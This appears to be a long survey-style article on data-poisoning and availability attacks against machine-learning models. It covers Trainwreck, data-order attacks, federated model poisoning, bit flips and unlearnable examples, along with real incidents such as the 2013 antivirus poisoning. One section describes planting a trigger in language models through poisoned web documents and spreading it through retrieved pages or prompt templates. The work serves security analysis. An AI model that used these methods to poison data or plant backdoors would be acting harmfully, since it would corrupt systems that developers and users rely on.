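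None of these attacks on deep networks did as much damage as the one on SpamBayes, which lowered average accuracy by 15.5 points with 1% poison and no optimization. Even with an error rate of 19%, ResNet-18 is much better than always giving the same answer, which would be wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10. But its owner would probably have an earlier model to use instead, and a loss of 14 points compared with that model is more than enough to make the new one not worth deploying.

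An attacker can make a network misclassify a particular input even when its average accuracy is good. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with slightly perturbed ones to make the network misclassify one chosen airplane photograph as a specific other class. They succeeded 79% of the time on average, although some photographs were much harder than others. Lowering accuracy on all inputs is harder because the poisoned images have to counteract the clean examples of every class.

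### Trainwreck

An attacker who can reach the whole training set can alter more than a few percent of it. In *Trainwreck*, Zahálka (2023) assumes that the attacker breaks into the victim's computers, downloads the training images, perturbs them and puts them back. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of network the victim will train.

The attack tries to blur the boundaries between similar classes:

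1. A publicly available network converts every image into a list of features. For each pair of classes, the attacker compares how the values of each feature are distributed, and finds the most similar other class for every class.
2. He trains a surrogate model on the victim's data.
3. For each class, he computes one universal perturbation that pushes its images toward the most similar class. He goes through the images in turn, and whenever the surrogate still recognizes one, he adds a PGD perturbation aimed at the other class and clips the total to 8/255.
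4. He adds the result to a chosen share of the images in the class and leaves their labels alone.

The number of images in each class stays the same, and the changes are hard to see. But if the attacker perturbs every image, a network trained on them learns almost nothing useful about normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of two networks trained from scratch fell from 90% to 11% and from 88% to 12%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their accuracy fell from 69% and 63% to below 2%.

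Zahálka found that the attack had little effect when it perturbed fewer than half of the images and a moderate effect between 50% and 80%, and that accuracy dropped quickly above 80%. The network evidently learns enough from the remaining clean images to perform its task, which limits any attempt to spoil a whole dataset.

The attack also did much less against a large network already trained on other photographs. When the victim trained only the final layer on the perturbed images, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 97.95% to 96.00%. Accuracy fell to 89.65% when Zahálka instead used a cruder attack, swapping a quarter of the images with images from similar classes so that they had the wrong labels. The same swap lowered the accuracy of one network trained from scratch by 18 points, far more than the label-flipping results of Lu and colleagues would suggest, but anyone who looked through the images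 would notice trucks labeled as cars.

The access that Trainwreck requires would also let an attacker delete the data. Zahálka's answer is that deletion is obvious, while an engineer may blame a mediocre model on its design or its training settings. He approximates the total cost to the victim as

accuracy lost × time until the victim removes the cause

By this measure, a 10-point loss of accuracy that lasts 200 days does as much damage as an 80-point loss that lasts 25 days. The attacker can choose the share of perturbed images with this trade-off in mind. A victim who has kept a clean copy of the files can detect the change by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the two sets.

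### Changing only the order of the data

An attacker may be able to harm a network without changing any training example. Networks usually learn from a few examples at a time, so the order of the examples affects the result. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that reordering these small batches can disrupt training, and that a single pass through the data in an order the attacker chose can sometimes undo earlier progress.

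Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, a paper from September 2026, aim at a particular weakness. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs to a number z and outputs

max(0, z)

If z is negative for every training example, the unit always outputs zero. Its gradient is then zero too, so training stops adjusting its weights, and it may output zero permanently. Engineers call this a dying unit.

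The attack tries to cause this by choosing which examples come first. It tries each unused image from a pool of 5,000 as the next training example and keeps the one that makes the sum of the weights in a chosen layer smallest. Smaller weights should make negative values of z more likely. The attacker needs full knowledge of the network, the penalty and the training data, and control over the order of the examples. An insider or someone who has compromised a training service could have this knowledge and control.

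Li and colleagues placed 100 images selected in this way ahead of the rest of the 60,000 MNIST training images. After five passes through the data, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% in normal training. This is weak evidence of an effect, because each setting was run only once. Moving 20 images to the front lowered accuracy by 0.54 points, but moving 50 lowered it by only 0.26, which suggests that chance plays a large part. The researchers didn't measure how many units had died, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack works in the way they intended.

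They got a larger effect by adding data. They took a network whose weights they had already pushed into a harmful state and generated artificial images whose gradients matched chosen updates in that state. They then added 200 of these images (r = 0.33%), all labeled as the same digit, to a new network's training data, shuffled the data, and trained the network on it. For nine of the ten digits, accuracy after five passes through the data was about 86% to 88%, compared with about 96% in normal training.

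This appears to be far more damage for the budget than Lu and colleagues achieved on MNIST, but the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Lu and colleagues trained the networks they attacked for 100 passes through the data. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, some networks recovered within five passes, including the one that received 2,000 artificial images, 200 for each digit. The loss of about ten points could also mean that the classifier stopped recognizing one of the ten digits. If so, the error rates for each digit would show it, and the attack would be narrower than the average suggests.

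### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current weights w. Each of n participants trains the model on its own data and returns a proposed change uᵢ, and the server applies the average:

w ← w + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n

A hostile participant can skip training and return any numbers he likes. Suppose 99 honest phones each send an update that raises a certain weight by 1. If the attacker's phone sends one that lowers it by 199, the average is −1, so the weight in the shared model falls when it should rise. In an untargeted attack, he does this to as many weights as he can to raise the error rate for everyone. This is called model poisoning, and it gives the attacker more control than poisoning the data on his phone would, because unmodified training software limits the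 effect of bad data on the update.

If the server limits every proposed change to between −1 and 1, the lowest value the attacker can send is −1, and the average is still 0.98. The attacker then needs many hostile participants, each sending a harmful change small enough to pass for an honest one.

Published attacks on federated learning often assume that the attacker controls a large share of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) found that under the conditions of real federated systems, realistic shares of hostile clients do little harm. One reason is that the server rarely selects a hostile client. If an attacker controls 1,000 of a million phones and the server picks 100 at random for each round, about 90% of rounds include no hostile phone, and most of the others include just one. If the server also limits the size of each update, that phone can shift the average only slightly,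 and the honest updates in the following rounds pull the model back.

The finding is less reassuring for small federations, because an attacker who takes over one of ten hospitals training a model together controls a tenth of the updates in every round.

### Language models and faults that need a trigger

To poison a language model, an attacker can publish documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them as training data. In October 2025, researchers reported that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to teach models of different sizes to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared in the input, even though larger models are trained on more text. If the necessary number stays the same while the training data grows tenfold, the necessary share falls to a tenth.

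This seems to contradict the experiments on image classifiers, where a small share of poison could do only limited damage. The likely explanation is that the trigger is rare, so the poison has little to outweigh. To make a model fail on ordinary text, the poison would have to outweigh everything the model learns about ordinary text from clean documents. If the trigger hardly ever occurs in those documents, the model learns almost nothing from them about what should follow it. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was most effective against rare words for much the same reason. The study therefore doesn't show that a fixed number of documents could make a language model useless in general.

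Whether a fault of this kind counts as a loss of availability depends on who can get the trigger into the inputs. In the operational error formula, q is now the share of inputs that contain the trigger. If only the attacker knows the trigger and he uses it only in his own queries, q is close to zero for everyone else, and the system fails only for him.

Backdoors in classifiers usually have little effect on inputs without the trigger. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a backdoor changed clean accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.15 percentage points across all the classifiers and poisoning rates tested. On a similar collection of clothing images, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier with 20% of its training data poisoned, even though the trigger worked more than 99% of the time. An owner who tested such a model on clean data would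 have little reason to reject it.

The attacker can raise q if he can put the trigger into other people's inputs. He could hide it in a web page that a question-answering system retrieves, or in a program's prompt template. If every request contains the trigger, every answer is gibberish, and the system is as unavailable as if the server were down. He could also choose a trigger that his victims type themselves, such as the name of a competitor's product. The model would then fail for that competitor's customers but work for everyone else, which is a targeted availability attack in the Berkeley scheme.

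NIST classes backdoors as integrity violations. That label fits a backdoor that makes a model give answers the attacker can use, such as letting his malware through. It fits less well when the backdoor makes the model produce gibberish, because the attacker then gains only that someone doesn't get a proper answer.

A whole class of ordinary inputs can serve as the trigger. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound, changing the labels of 48 trucks to "car" made the classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Those 48 were 0.5% of all the training examples but roughly a sixth of the trucks, which made up about 3% of the data. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misclassifying every truck could lower it by at most about three points, and the fact that it didn't fall at all suggests that either the original classifier was already bad at trucks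 or the new one did slightly better on other vehicles. The poisoned classifier is useless for counting trucks, and no attacker has to be present when it fails.

### Changing the weights directly

All attacks through training are indirect, because the attacker chooses the data from which the victim's training procedure computes the weights. An attacker who can write to the weights can do more damage with a smaller change. Lu and colleagues compared the two on the convolutional network for MNIST. The poison from their 2022 attack changed the weights by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. When they instead changed the weights directly, in a direction chosen to do harm, a 50% change lowered accuracy by 24.8 points, and a 100% change lowered it by 86.2 points, to 13%, barely better than guessing.

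The smallest possible change to a stored weight is to flip one bit, and what it does depends on which bit it is. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m:

weight = ± (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, the stored exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by only about 0.00000006, a negligible amount. Flipping the first bit of the exponent raises e to 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Multiplying by this weight can then produce a number large enough to outweigh all the others, and the classifier may give the same answer for every input.

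Networks that store their weights as 8-bit integers are less vulnerable to a single bit flip. One flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps on its 256-value scale, so an attacker would normally have to find several important weights and flip a bit in each.

An attacker doesn't necessarily need permission to write to the memory that holds the model. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring rows. Researchers first demonstrated this on computers' main memory. In 2025, researchers extended the attack to the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most large neural networks, and showed that bit flips there could ruin a model's accuracy.

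Flipping bits in a model's weights does the most damage per change. The 2023 poisoning attack on ResNet-18 needed about 1,050 images to lower accuracy by 14 points, while one flipped bit in the wrong place can destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. However, the access needed to flip bits is harder to get. The attacker has to run his own program on the same processor as the victim's model, find memory cells that flip, and get an important weight stored in one of them. Memory with error correction can also repair an isolated flip before the model uses the weight. A bit flipped in working memory lasts only until the operator reloads the weights from an intact copy, whereas a poisoned model has to be retrained or replaced.

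## Can perturbing a whole dataset keep models from learning from it?

In the Trainwreck attack, an intruder perturbs a victim's training images so that networks learn almost nothing useful from them. The owner of the images can do the same thing to protect them. People who post photographs online can't easily stop companies from collecting them to train a model, but they can perturb the photographs before posting so that models trained on them perform badly on normal data. Researchers call training data perturbed in this way unlearnable examples.

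The usual roles are reversed here, since the defender is the owner who perturbs the data and the attacker is whoever trains a model on it without permission. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such protections, calls the owner the protector and the trainer the adversary. Many papers still call the technique an availability attack, which fits its effect, because the trainer ends up with a model too inaccurate to use. The technique could also serve as an ordinary attack. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone could use it to spoil public datasets and so deny service to legitimate developers.

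The owner has to add the perturbations before he publishes the data, and he can't change them or influence the training afterward. The perturbations also must not spoil the photographs, so most methods change no color value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ideally, he would choose the perturbations that give the trained model the highest error on clean inputs. This is the same two-level problem that an attacker faces when he poisons a neural network, except that the owner makes small changes to every image instead of adding a few bad ones. The problem is hard to solve directly, so practical methods solve an easier one.

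### Error-minimizing noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced a method that makes the training data too easy. They look for noise δ that lowers the training penalty L:

minimize over w: Σ [ minimum over δᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training has the same form, except that its inner step raises the penalty. Here both steps lower it, one by adjusting the weights w of a network and the other by adjusting the noise:

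1. Train the network on the perturbed images for a small number of steps.
2. Run PGD in reverse on each image, so that the noise lowers the penalty: x′ ← P(x′ − α·sign(∇L)).
3. Repeat both steps until the network's training error falls below a chosen level.

The network must not train for too long between noise updates. Otherwise it would probably learn the content of the images, and the noise could add little.

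The usual penalty for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability that it gives to the right class. The derivative of this penalty with respect to the right class's score is p − 1, which has a magnitude of 0.5 when p is 50% but only 0.01 when p is 99%. Once a network has learned to classify the images by their noise, its penalty is close to zero and its weights hardly change, even though it has learned very little about what the photographs show. Its training error is low, so a trainer who doesn't test it on clean photographs may not notice the problem.

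Huang and colleagues added noise to every training image in CIFAR-10 and trained new networks on the altered images. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 94.8% to 19.9%, where random guessing would give 10%. The noise also lowered the accuracy of networks with other designs, though VGG-11 still reached 29%.

The owner can also use a single noise pattern for each class instead of one for each image. This is quicker, and it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy further, to 16.4% on CIFAR-10 and to 4% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. But a pattern is easier to discover when all the images in a class share it.

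Even random noise can keep models from learning from a dataset if every image in a class gets the same pattern. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, networks learned real content for about 15 passes through the data before relying on the random pattern, so a trainer could avoid the problem by stopping early. Error-minimizing noise kept accuracy below 23% throughout training.

### Error-maximizing perturbations

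Huang and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD to compute a separate adversarial perturbation for each training image. Although ordinary adversarial perturbations like these raise a model's error, networks learned almost as well from the perturbed images as from the originals.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, got the opposite result. They also used a trained network to compute perturbations that push each image toward a wrong class, and kept the original labels. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the difference to the number of steps, which Fowl and colleagues raised to 250. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a version of this attack that aims at chosen wrong classes lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19%, compared with 25% for error-minimizing noise.

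Fowl and colleagues also trained networks on the same perturbed images with the wrong classes as labels, and these networks learned something useful about normal photographs. The perturbations therefore contain real features of the wrong class, although people can't see them. If the owner perturbs photographs of cats toward "dog" but keeps the label "cat", a network trained on them learns that dog features mean "cat" and may well label a clean photograph of a dog as a cat. Error-minimizing noise works in the other direction, by adding a pattern that makes the correct label easier to predict. In both cases, the rule the network learns fails on clean photographs.

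### Noise as a shortcut

Any feature that predicts the label lowers the training penalty, whether it is part of a photograph's content or part of the noise. Networks tend to pick up the simplest such feature first, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, a cow detector may learn to recognize grass. On this account, unlearnable examples work because the noise is a simpler clue to the label than the content.

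Liu and colleagues tested this by moving the noise from one image to another. They trained ResNet-18 on images perturbed with their own method, then added the noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test photographs. The network predicted the label of the image the noise came from 96% of the time. It correctly classified only 22% of its own training images when they were shown without noise. Several other methods gave similar results, but with a variant of error-minimizing noise designed to withstand adversarial training, the network predicted the noise's label only 18% of the time. A network trained on those images must therefore have learned something other than a simple link between noise and label.

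If the noise only has to be a simple clue, the owner shouldn't need a deep network to design it. Liu and colleagues used a linear classifier, which just multiplies the color values by weights and adds them up. They first train it on the clean images and then choose each δ to minimize

λ·CE(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ)·KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

The first term is small if the linear classifier f can predict the label y from δ alone. The second is small if the classifier assigns every class about the same probability when given the image without δ. The weight λ is 0.9, so the first term dominates. The owner publishes x − δ. A simple rule can then learn little from the image itself, but it can easily use the subtracted pattern.

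Perturbing all of CIFAR-10 this way lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8%. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 2.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.0% to 2.3% on 100 classes of ImageNet, where guessing would give 1%. Designing the noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for the original error-minimizing method. An older method draws random patterns that a linear rule can separate by class, without using a classifier. It takes less than three seconds and lowered accuracy to 24% in the same tests.

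Liu and colleagues go further and propose that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. They test this with FGSM, the single-step attack, which is most effective against models whose output is close to linear in the input. An FGSM attack with changes of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44 points when half of the training images had the new noise, and by 28 points when the network was trained only on the clean half. Seven other methods also made networks more vulnerable. This measure is indirect, and the result fits the shortcut account just as well, because a network that has learned to rely on faint patterns would be easier to fool with them even if it were no more linear.

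### When part of the data is clean

A trainer who collects photographs from the whole web will mostly get clean ones. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Liu and colleagues perturbed different shares of the images with their method.

| Share of images perturbed | Trained on the clean images alone | Trained on all the images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.8% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
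| 90% | 68.8% | 74.8% |
| 100% | – | 12.8% |

Even when nine images in ten were perturbed, the network did slightly better when trained on all the images than on the clean ones alone. Accuracy fell sharply only when almost no clean images remained. The other seven methods followed the same pattern, with accuracies between 70% and 82% when 90% of the images were perturbed. Trainwreck also did little damage until it perturbed most of the dataset.

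Liu and colleagues derive this from a property of the gradients. Let β be the share of perturbed images, and let L_c and L_u be the average penalties on the clean and the perturbed images. A training step of size η changes the penalty on the clean images by about

−η·∇L_c · [β·∇L_u + (1 − β)·∇L_c]

If the two gradients are perpendicular, their product is zero, and the change is

−η·(1 − β)·‖∇L_c‖²

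Training on only the clean images with a smaller step size would have the same effect, so the perturbed images slow the learning down but don't work against it.

The gradients become nearly perpendicular only after training begins. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With their own method, the cosine fell from 0.63 before training to close to zero after three passes through the data. In the first passes, training on the perturbed images therefore moves the weights in a direction that also helps with clean ones, which may explain why the perturbed images add a few points of accuracy.

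Unlearnable examples lower ResNet-18's accuracy by only two or three percentage points when they make up half of the training data. The 2023 poisoning attack by Lu and colleagues lowered it far more with only a few percent of the data. A single owner therefore cannot ruin a large model by perturbing his own photographs.

The effect may depend on how much of a class is perturbed rather than how much of the whole dataset. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only one class, the network lost accuracy mainly on that class and stayed about as accurate on the others. In face recognition, each person is a class, so someone who perturbed every photograph of himself that the trainer could find might keep the system from recognizing him. Old clean photographs would weaken this protection.

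### Removing the noise

Adversarial training undoes most of these methods. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, point out that error-minimizing noise keeps the penalty low only on the exact images that the owner published. Adversarial training perturbs those images again at each step, and the penalty rises, so the network keeps learning. They therefore design noise that keeps the penalty low even after the worst such change:

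minimize over w and δ: max over δ′ of L(f(x + δ + δ′; w), y)

This takes about 15 hours for CIFAR-10, and it works only against a trainer whose adversarial training uses small changes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, accuracy stayed at 43% when those changes were limited to 4/255, but reached 83% when the limit was 8/255.

Simpler countermeasures, such as turning the images gray or saving them as low-quality JPEG files, often work too. They can be far more effective than the random crops, flips and blends of images that trainers commonly use to augment their data, which barely weaken most kinds of noise. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same experiments, with every image perturbed. The JPEG files have a quality setting of 10 out of 100, and adversarial training uses changes of up to 8/255.

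| Noise | Ordinary training | Gray images | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 89% | 84% | 81% |
| Error-minimizing | 25% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Error-maximizing, toward chosen classes | 19% | 19% | 83% | 78% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 23% | 69% | 83% | 83% |
| From a linear classifier | 13% | 17% | 77% | 79% |

Strong compression recovers most of the accuracy for every kind of noise here, and converting the images to gray recovers all of it for the original method. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *FUSE*. They found that a filter that removes fine detail makes existing unlearnable examples learnable again, so the noise must lie mainly in the fine detail. JPEG compression discards much of the same detail but keeps the shapes of objects. Their method designs the noise in steps and deletes a random band of detail, fine or coarse, at each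 step, so that whatever remains has to work by itself.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 earlier methods against seven countermeasures, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One countermeasure, purification, uses a generative model to redraw each image without the noise. It brought accuracy to at least 82% for ten of the 12 methods, and at least one of the seven countermeasures did so for 11. A trainer can try several countermeasures and keep the one that works best on a small set of clean photographs. The owner's perturbation therefore has to withstand all of them, and its average performance across countermeasures is a poor measure of protection.

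Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that combines ordinary pixel noise with a shift in the overall level of red, green and blue that is fixed for each class. With the pixel noise alone, models still reached 81% accuracy when the images were JPEG-compressed before training. With the color shift alone, they reached 64% when the images were converted to grayscale. Using both perturbations reduced these figures to 31% and 12%. Against the combined perturbations, purification still raised accuracy to 57%, and adjusting each image's color channels before compressing it raised accuracy to 68%.

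That comparison also isn't quite fair to the older methods, because the color shift is added to pixel noise that already uses the full 8/255. Larger changes can make a big difference. The best of the 12 older methods by average accuracy applies a different blur-like filter to each class and changes color values by about 22 out of 255 on average. When Liu and colleagues limited this filter's changes to 8/255, accuracy under ordinary training rose from 25% to 87%.

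A trainer who recovers the data can still be worse off than one with clean data. Adversarial training takes extra computation, and on images perturbed with the linear method it reached at most 83% accuracy, eight points less than ordinary training on clean images. Liu and colleagues count this as a practical victory for the data's owner. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend measuring protection by how much extra data and computation a trainer needs to get a usable model. By that measure, the original error-minimizing noise offers almost no protection, because a trainer can defeat it by turning the images gray, which takes almost no computation.

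### Pretrained models

Most of these tests train networks from random weights, but in practice people often fine-tune a network already trained on other images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With error-minimizing noise on all of CIFAR-10, the pretrained network reached 62% accuracy, compared with 16% for a network trained from random weights. With noise from another method, the accuracies were 83% and 11%. The pretrained network reached only 84% on clean images, so the other method's noise had almost no effect on it.

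A pretrained network already has features that respond to the content of photographs, so the noise is no longer so much easier for it to use than the content. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones, a few at a time, the noise gradually became effective again.

The layers closest to the image seem to matter most. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) kept some of a pretrained network's four blocks of layers fixed and trained the rest on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. For one type of noise, accuracy was 79% with the first two blocks fixed but 12% with the last two fixed. They suggest that the early layers respond to natural shapes and textures and filter out noise that resembles neither. They also found that noise designed for one set of pretrained weights works less well on others, and a data owner usually can't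 know which weights the trainer will use.

Li and colleagues try to make the noise override the content. Their method gives each class i its own noise δⁱ and alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the pretrained network so that an image of class i with noise δⁱ gets its correct label i.
2. Adjust the noise so that an image of class i with the noise of another class j gets the wrong label j.

The second step makes the noise determine the network's prediction even when the image's content points to another class. The method starts with wrong classes that the network easily confuses with the right one and ends with the least similar ones. The method lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14%, and JPEG compression at a quality setting of 20 raised this only to 27%. At a setting of 10, accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 74% for clean images compressed at the same setting.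 On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network's accuracy was 21%, compared with 56% on clean data and 1% for guessing.

### Random guessing or the lowest possible accuracy?

Researchers disagree about how accurate a model trained on an unlearnable dataset should be. According to Liu and colleagues, some researchers, including Huang and colleagues, want accuracy as close as possible to random guessing. Others, including Fowl and colleagues, want it as low as possible, even below random guessing.

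A model whose accuracy is below chance may still have learned a lot. Suppose a network trained on ten classes labels every clean photograph as the class after the correct one in the list. Its accuracy is 0%, but it tells the ten classes apart perfectly. A trainer who checks a few clean photographs from each class will see the pattern and can raise the accuracy to 100% by renaming the outputs. Renaming doesn't help if the network guesses at random, so Liu and colleagues prefer the random-guessing criterion. They cite an earlier method that did lead a model to map one class to another.

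Both models are unusable as they stand. On ten equally common classes, the model that guesses at random does no better than one that always gives the same answer, and the model that shifts every label does worse. The shifted model would do more harm to someone who relied on it without testing it, but only until he found the pattern. Random guessing is therefore closer to a lasting loss of availability. An owner who only wants to make the model unusable does not need to reduce its accuracy to 10%, because a trainer with any reasonable alternative would give up a ten-class model at a much higher accuracy.

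When part of the data is clean, protection can work almost as intended and still leave the trainer with a usable model. By Liu and colleagues' criterion, if 70% of the images are protected, the model should perform as if it had trained on the other 30% alone. In their experiments, such a model reached 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the protected images contributed very little. This is enough for an owner who only wants to keep others from benefiting from his photographs. A saboteur who wants the model to fail has to perturb nearly everything the trainer collects or use poison that counteracts what the network learns from clean images.

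## Do such attacks happen in practice, and how do operators detect them and recover?

The best-documented attack to raise a deployed system's error rate used only about 300 files. On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began treating three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service program and a utility called File Scout. Two Microsoft employees, Jia and Batchelder (2013), reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers. They concluded that someone had poisoned the company's automated systems the day before.

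The method resembled the 2006 attack on Autograph, the program that derives blocking rules from network traffic. The same two employees describe it in more detail in a set of slides, Batchelder and Jia (2013), *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*:

1. The attacker took clean files and inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus programs use to recognize malware.
2. He sent the files anonymously through Tor to VirusTotal, a service that collects data on suspicious files and shares them with security companies.
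3. Many of these companies wrote signatures for the files and passed them on to others.
4. Microsoft's system took the files for disguised malware and generated signatures for them, but based these on the clean part of the code.
5. The signatures then also matched the original, unaltered programs on customers' computers.

This was an availability attack under the false-positive definition, and the evidence for it is strong, because the victim publicly described it within months and identified some of the files. But the attack involved only three programs, a tiny share of the files that an antivirus program scans, so the overall false positive rate can hardly have changed. The system at fault was an automated pipeline that combined file analysis, reputation and other companies' verdicts, and the slides don't show how much of it was machine learning.

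Starting in late April, Microsoft received about 2,000 more files, which contained junk rather than working programs. Batchelder and Jia think the attacker was looking for weaknesses in one type of signature, which relied on a checksum so weak that unrelated files could share it. One junk file's signature also matched a harmless game emulator, which nearly caused another false positive.

### Who attacked the antivirus companies?

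Besides Microsoft, the attacks targeted the antivirus companies AVG and Avast. In a 2015 Reuters story, which iTnews published as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a former technology chief of AVG said doctored files had arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years. Avast found many altered network drivers.

Two anonymous former employees of the Russian company Kaspersky Lab made a much more disputed claim in the same story. They said the company had spent more than ten years tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files, partly to punish companies that copied its verdicts. Kaspersky denied this and said someone had attacked it in the same way in November 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft, and Avast's operating chief suspected malware writers who wanted some fun.

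Kaspersky did acknowledge an experiment in which it created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that they were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared them dangerous. Boris Sharov, the head of the Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test without mislabeling the files itself. He doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone, and argued that the trick works only on companies that don't analyze files themselves. There is therefore good evidence that someone induced false positives across the industry, but the claim that Kaspersky did it rests on two anonymous statements.

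### Gmail, Tay and other cases

Spammers have repeatedly tried to poison Gmail's filter so that it lets spam through. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which groups reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Because the spammers wanted false negatives, the Berkeley scheme would class these as indiscriminate integrity attacks rather than availability attacks. Bursztein worked on Google's defenses against abuse, so his account that the attempts took place is credible, but he gives no error rates and doesn't say that any of them succeeded.

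He also reports attacks that use feedback to make a system treat a legitimate competitor's content as abusive, and shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. This makes the unscrupulous business owner that Barreno and colleagues imagined more plausible. His main example, in which users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings in 2017, is weaker because it was an attempt to lower the app's ranking, not an attack on a classifier.

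Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of a company withdrawing a learning system after users manipulated it. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and suspended its account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Users had got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Vassilev and colleagues count this as a real poisoning attack. Tay became unavailable because its answers embarrassed Microsoft. Nobody was relying on it for correct answers, so the case only resembles an attack on error rate.

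The vulnerability database AVID (2023) describes an exercise in which Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, set out to disrupt an internal service on its Azure cloud. The team found a valid account, took data and tested adversarially perturbed inputs offline before using them on the live service. The exercise suggests that such inputs can be used to deny service, but only after a conventional break-in. It doesn't show that criminals want to do the same.

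More recently, the security company Trend Micro described a case it submitted to a public catalog of attacks as "based on" a real-world data poisoning attack on a model in the cloud. The company presents the case as a discovery by its own researchers, in connection with 1,453 models they found in online registries. This is weak evidence that an outsider damaged anyone's model, let alone raised its error rate.

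Most well-documented attacks on deployed classifiers are attempts to get something past them. Vassilev and colleagues mention more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers prefer simple tactics like these to the optimized perturbations that researchers study.

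### Do most applications need a robust model?

The scarcity of real cases is part of the argument of Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They advise most companies to maximize ordinary accuracy and deal with attacks by other means. Let A be a normal model's accuracy, p the share of its predictions that are under attack and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model is as accurate under attack as without one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only if

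z < p·A

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions are under attack, the robust version has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy by far more than this 0.95-point difference. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Madry and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 7.9 points.

Training costs strengthen the argument, since Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Suppose a robust model loses only half a point of accuracy and, with 1% of predictions under attack, avoids 4,500 errors per million predictions. If it costs an extra $90,000 to train and makes a million predictions before the company replaces it, it pays for itself only if an error costs more than $20.

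The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but probably not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

z < k·p·A / (1 − p + k·p)

With k = 10, the same company could accept a loss of 8.7 points instead of 0.95. That would justify adversarial training only if the robust model stopped every attack, and real ones don't. With the accuracies that Madry and colleagues measured, and 1% of inputs under attack, an error under attack has to do about 18 times as much harm as an ordinary one before adversarial training is worthwhile.

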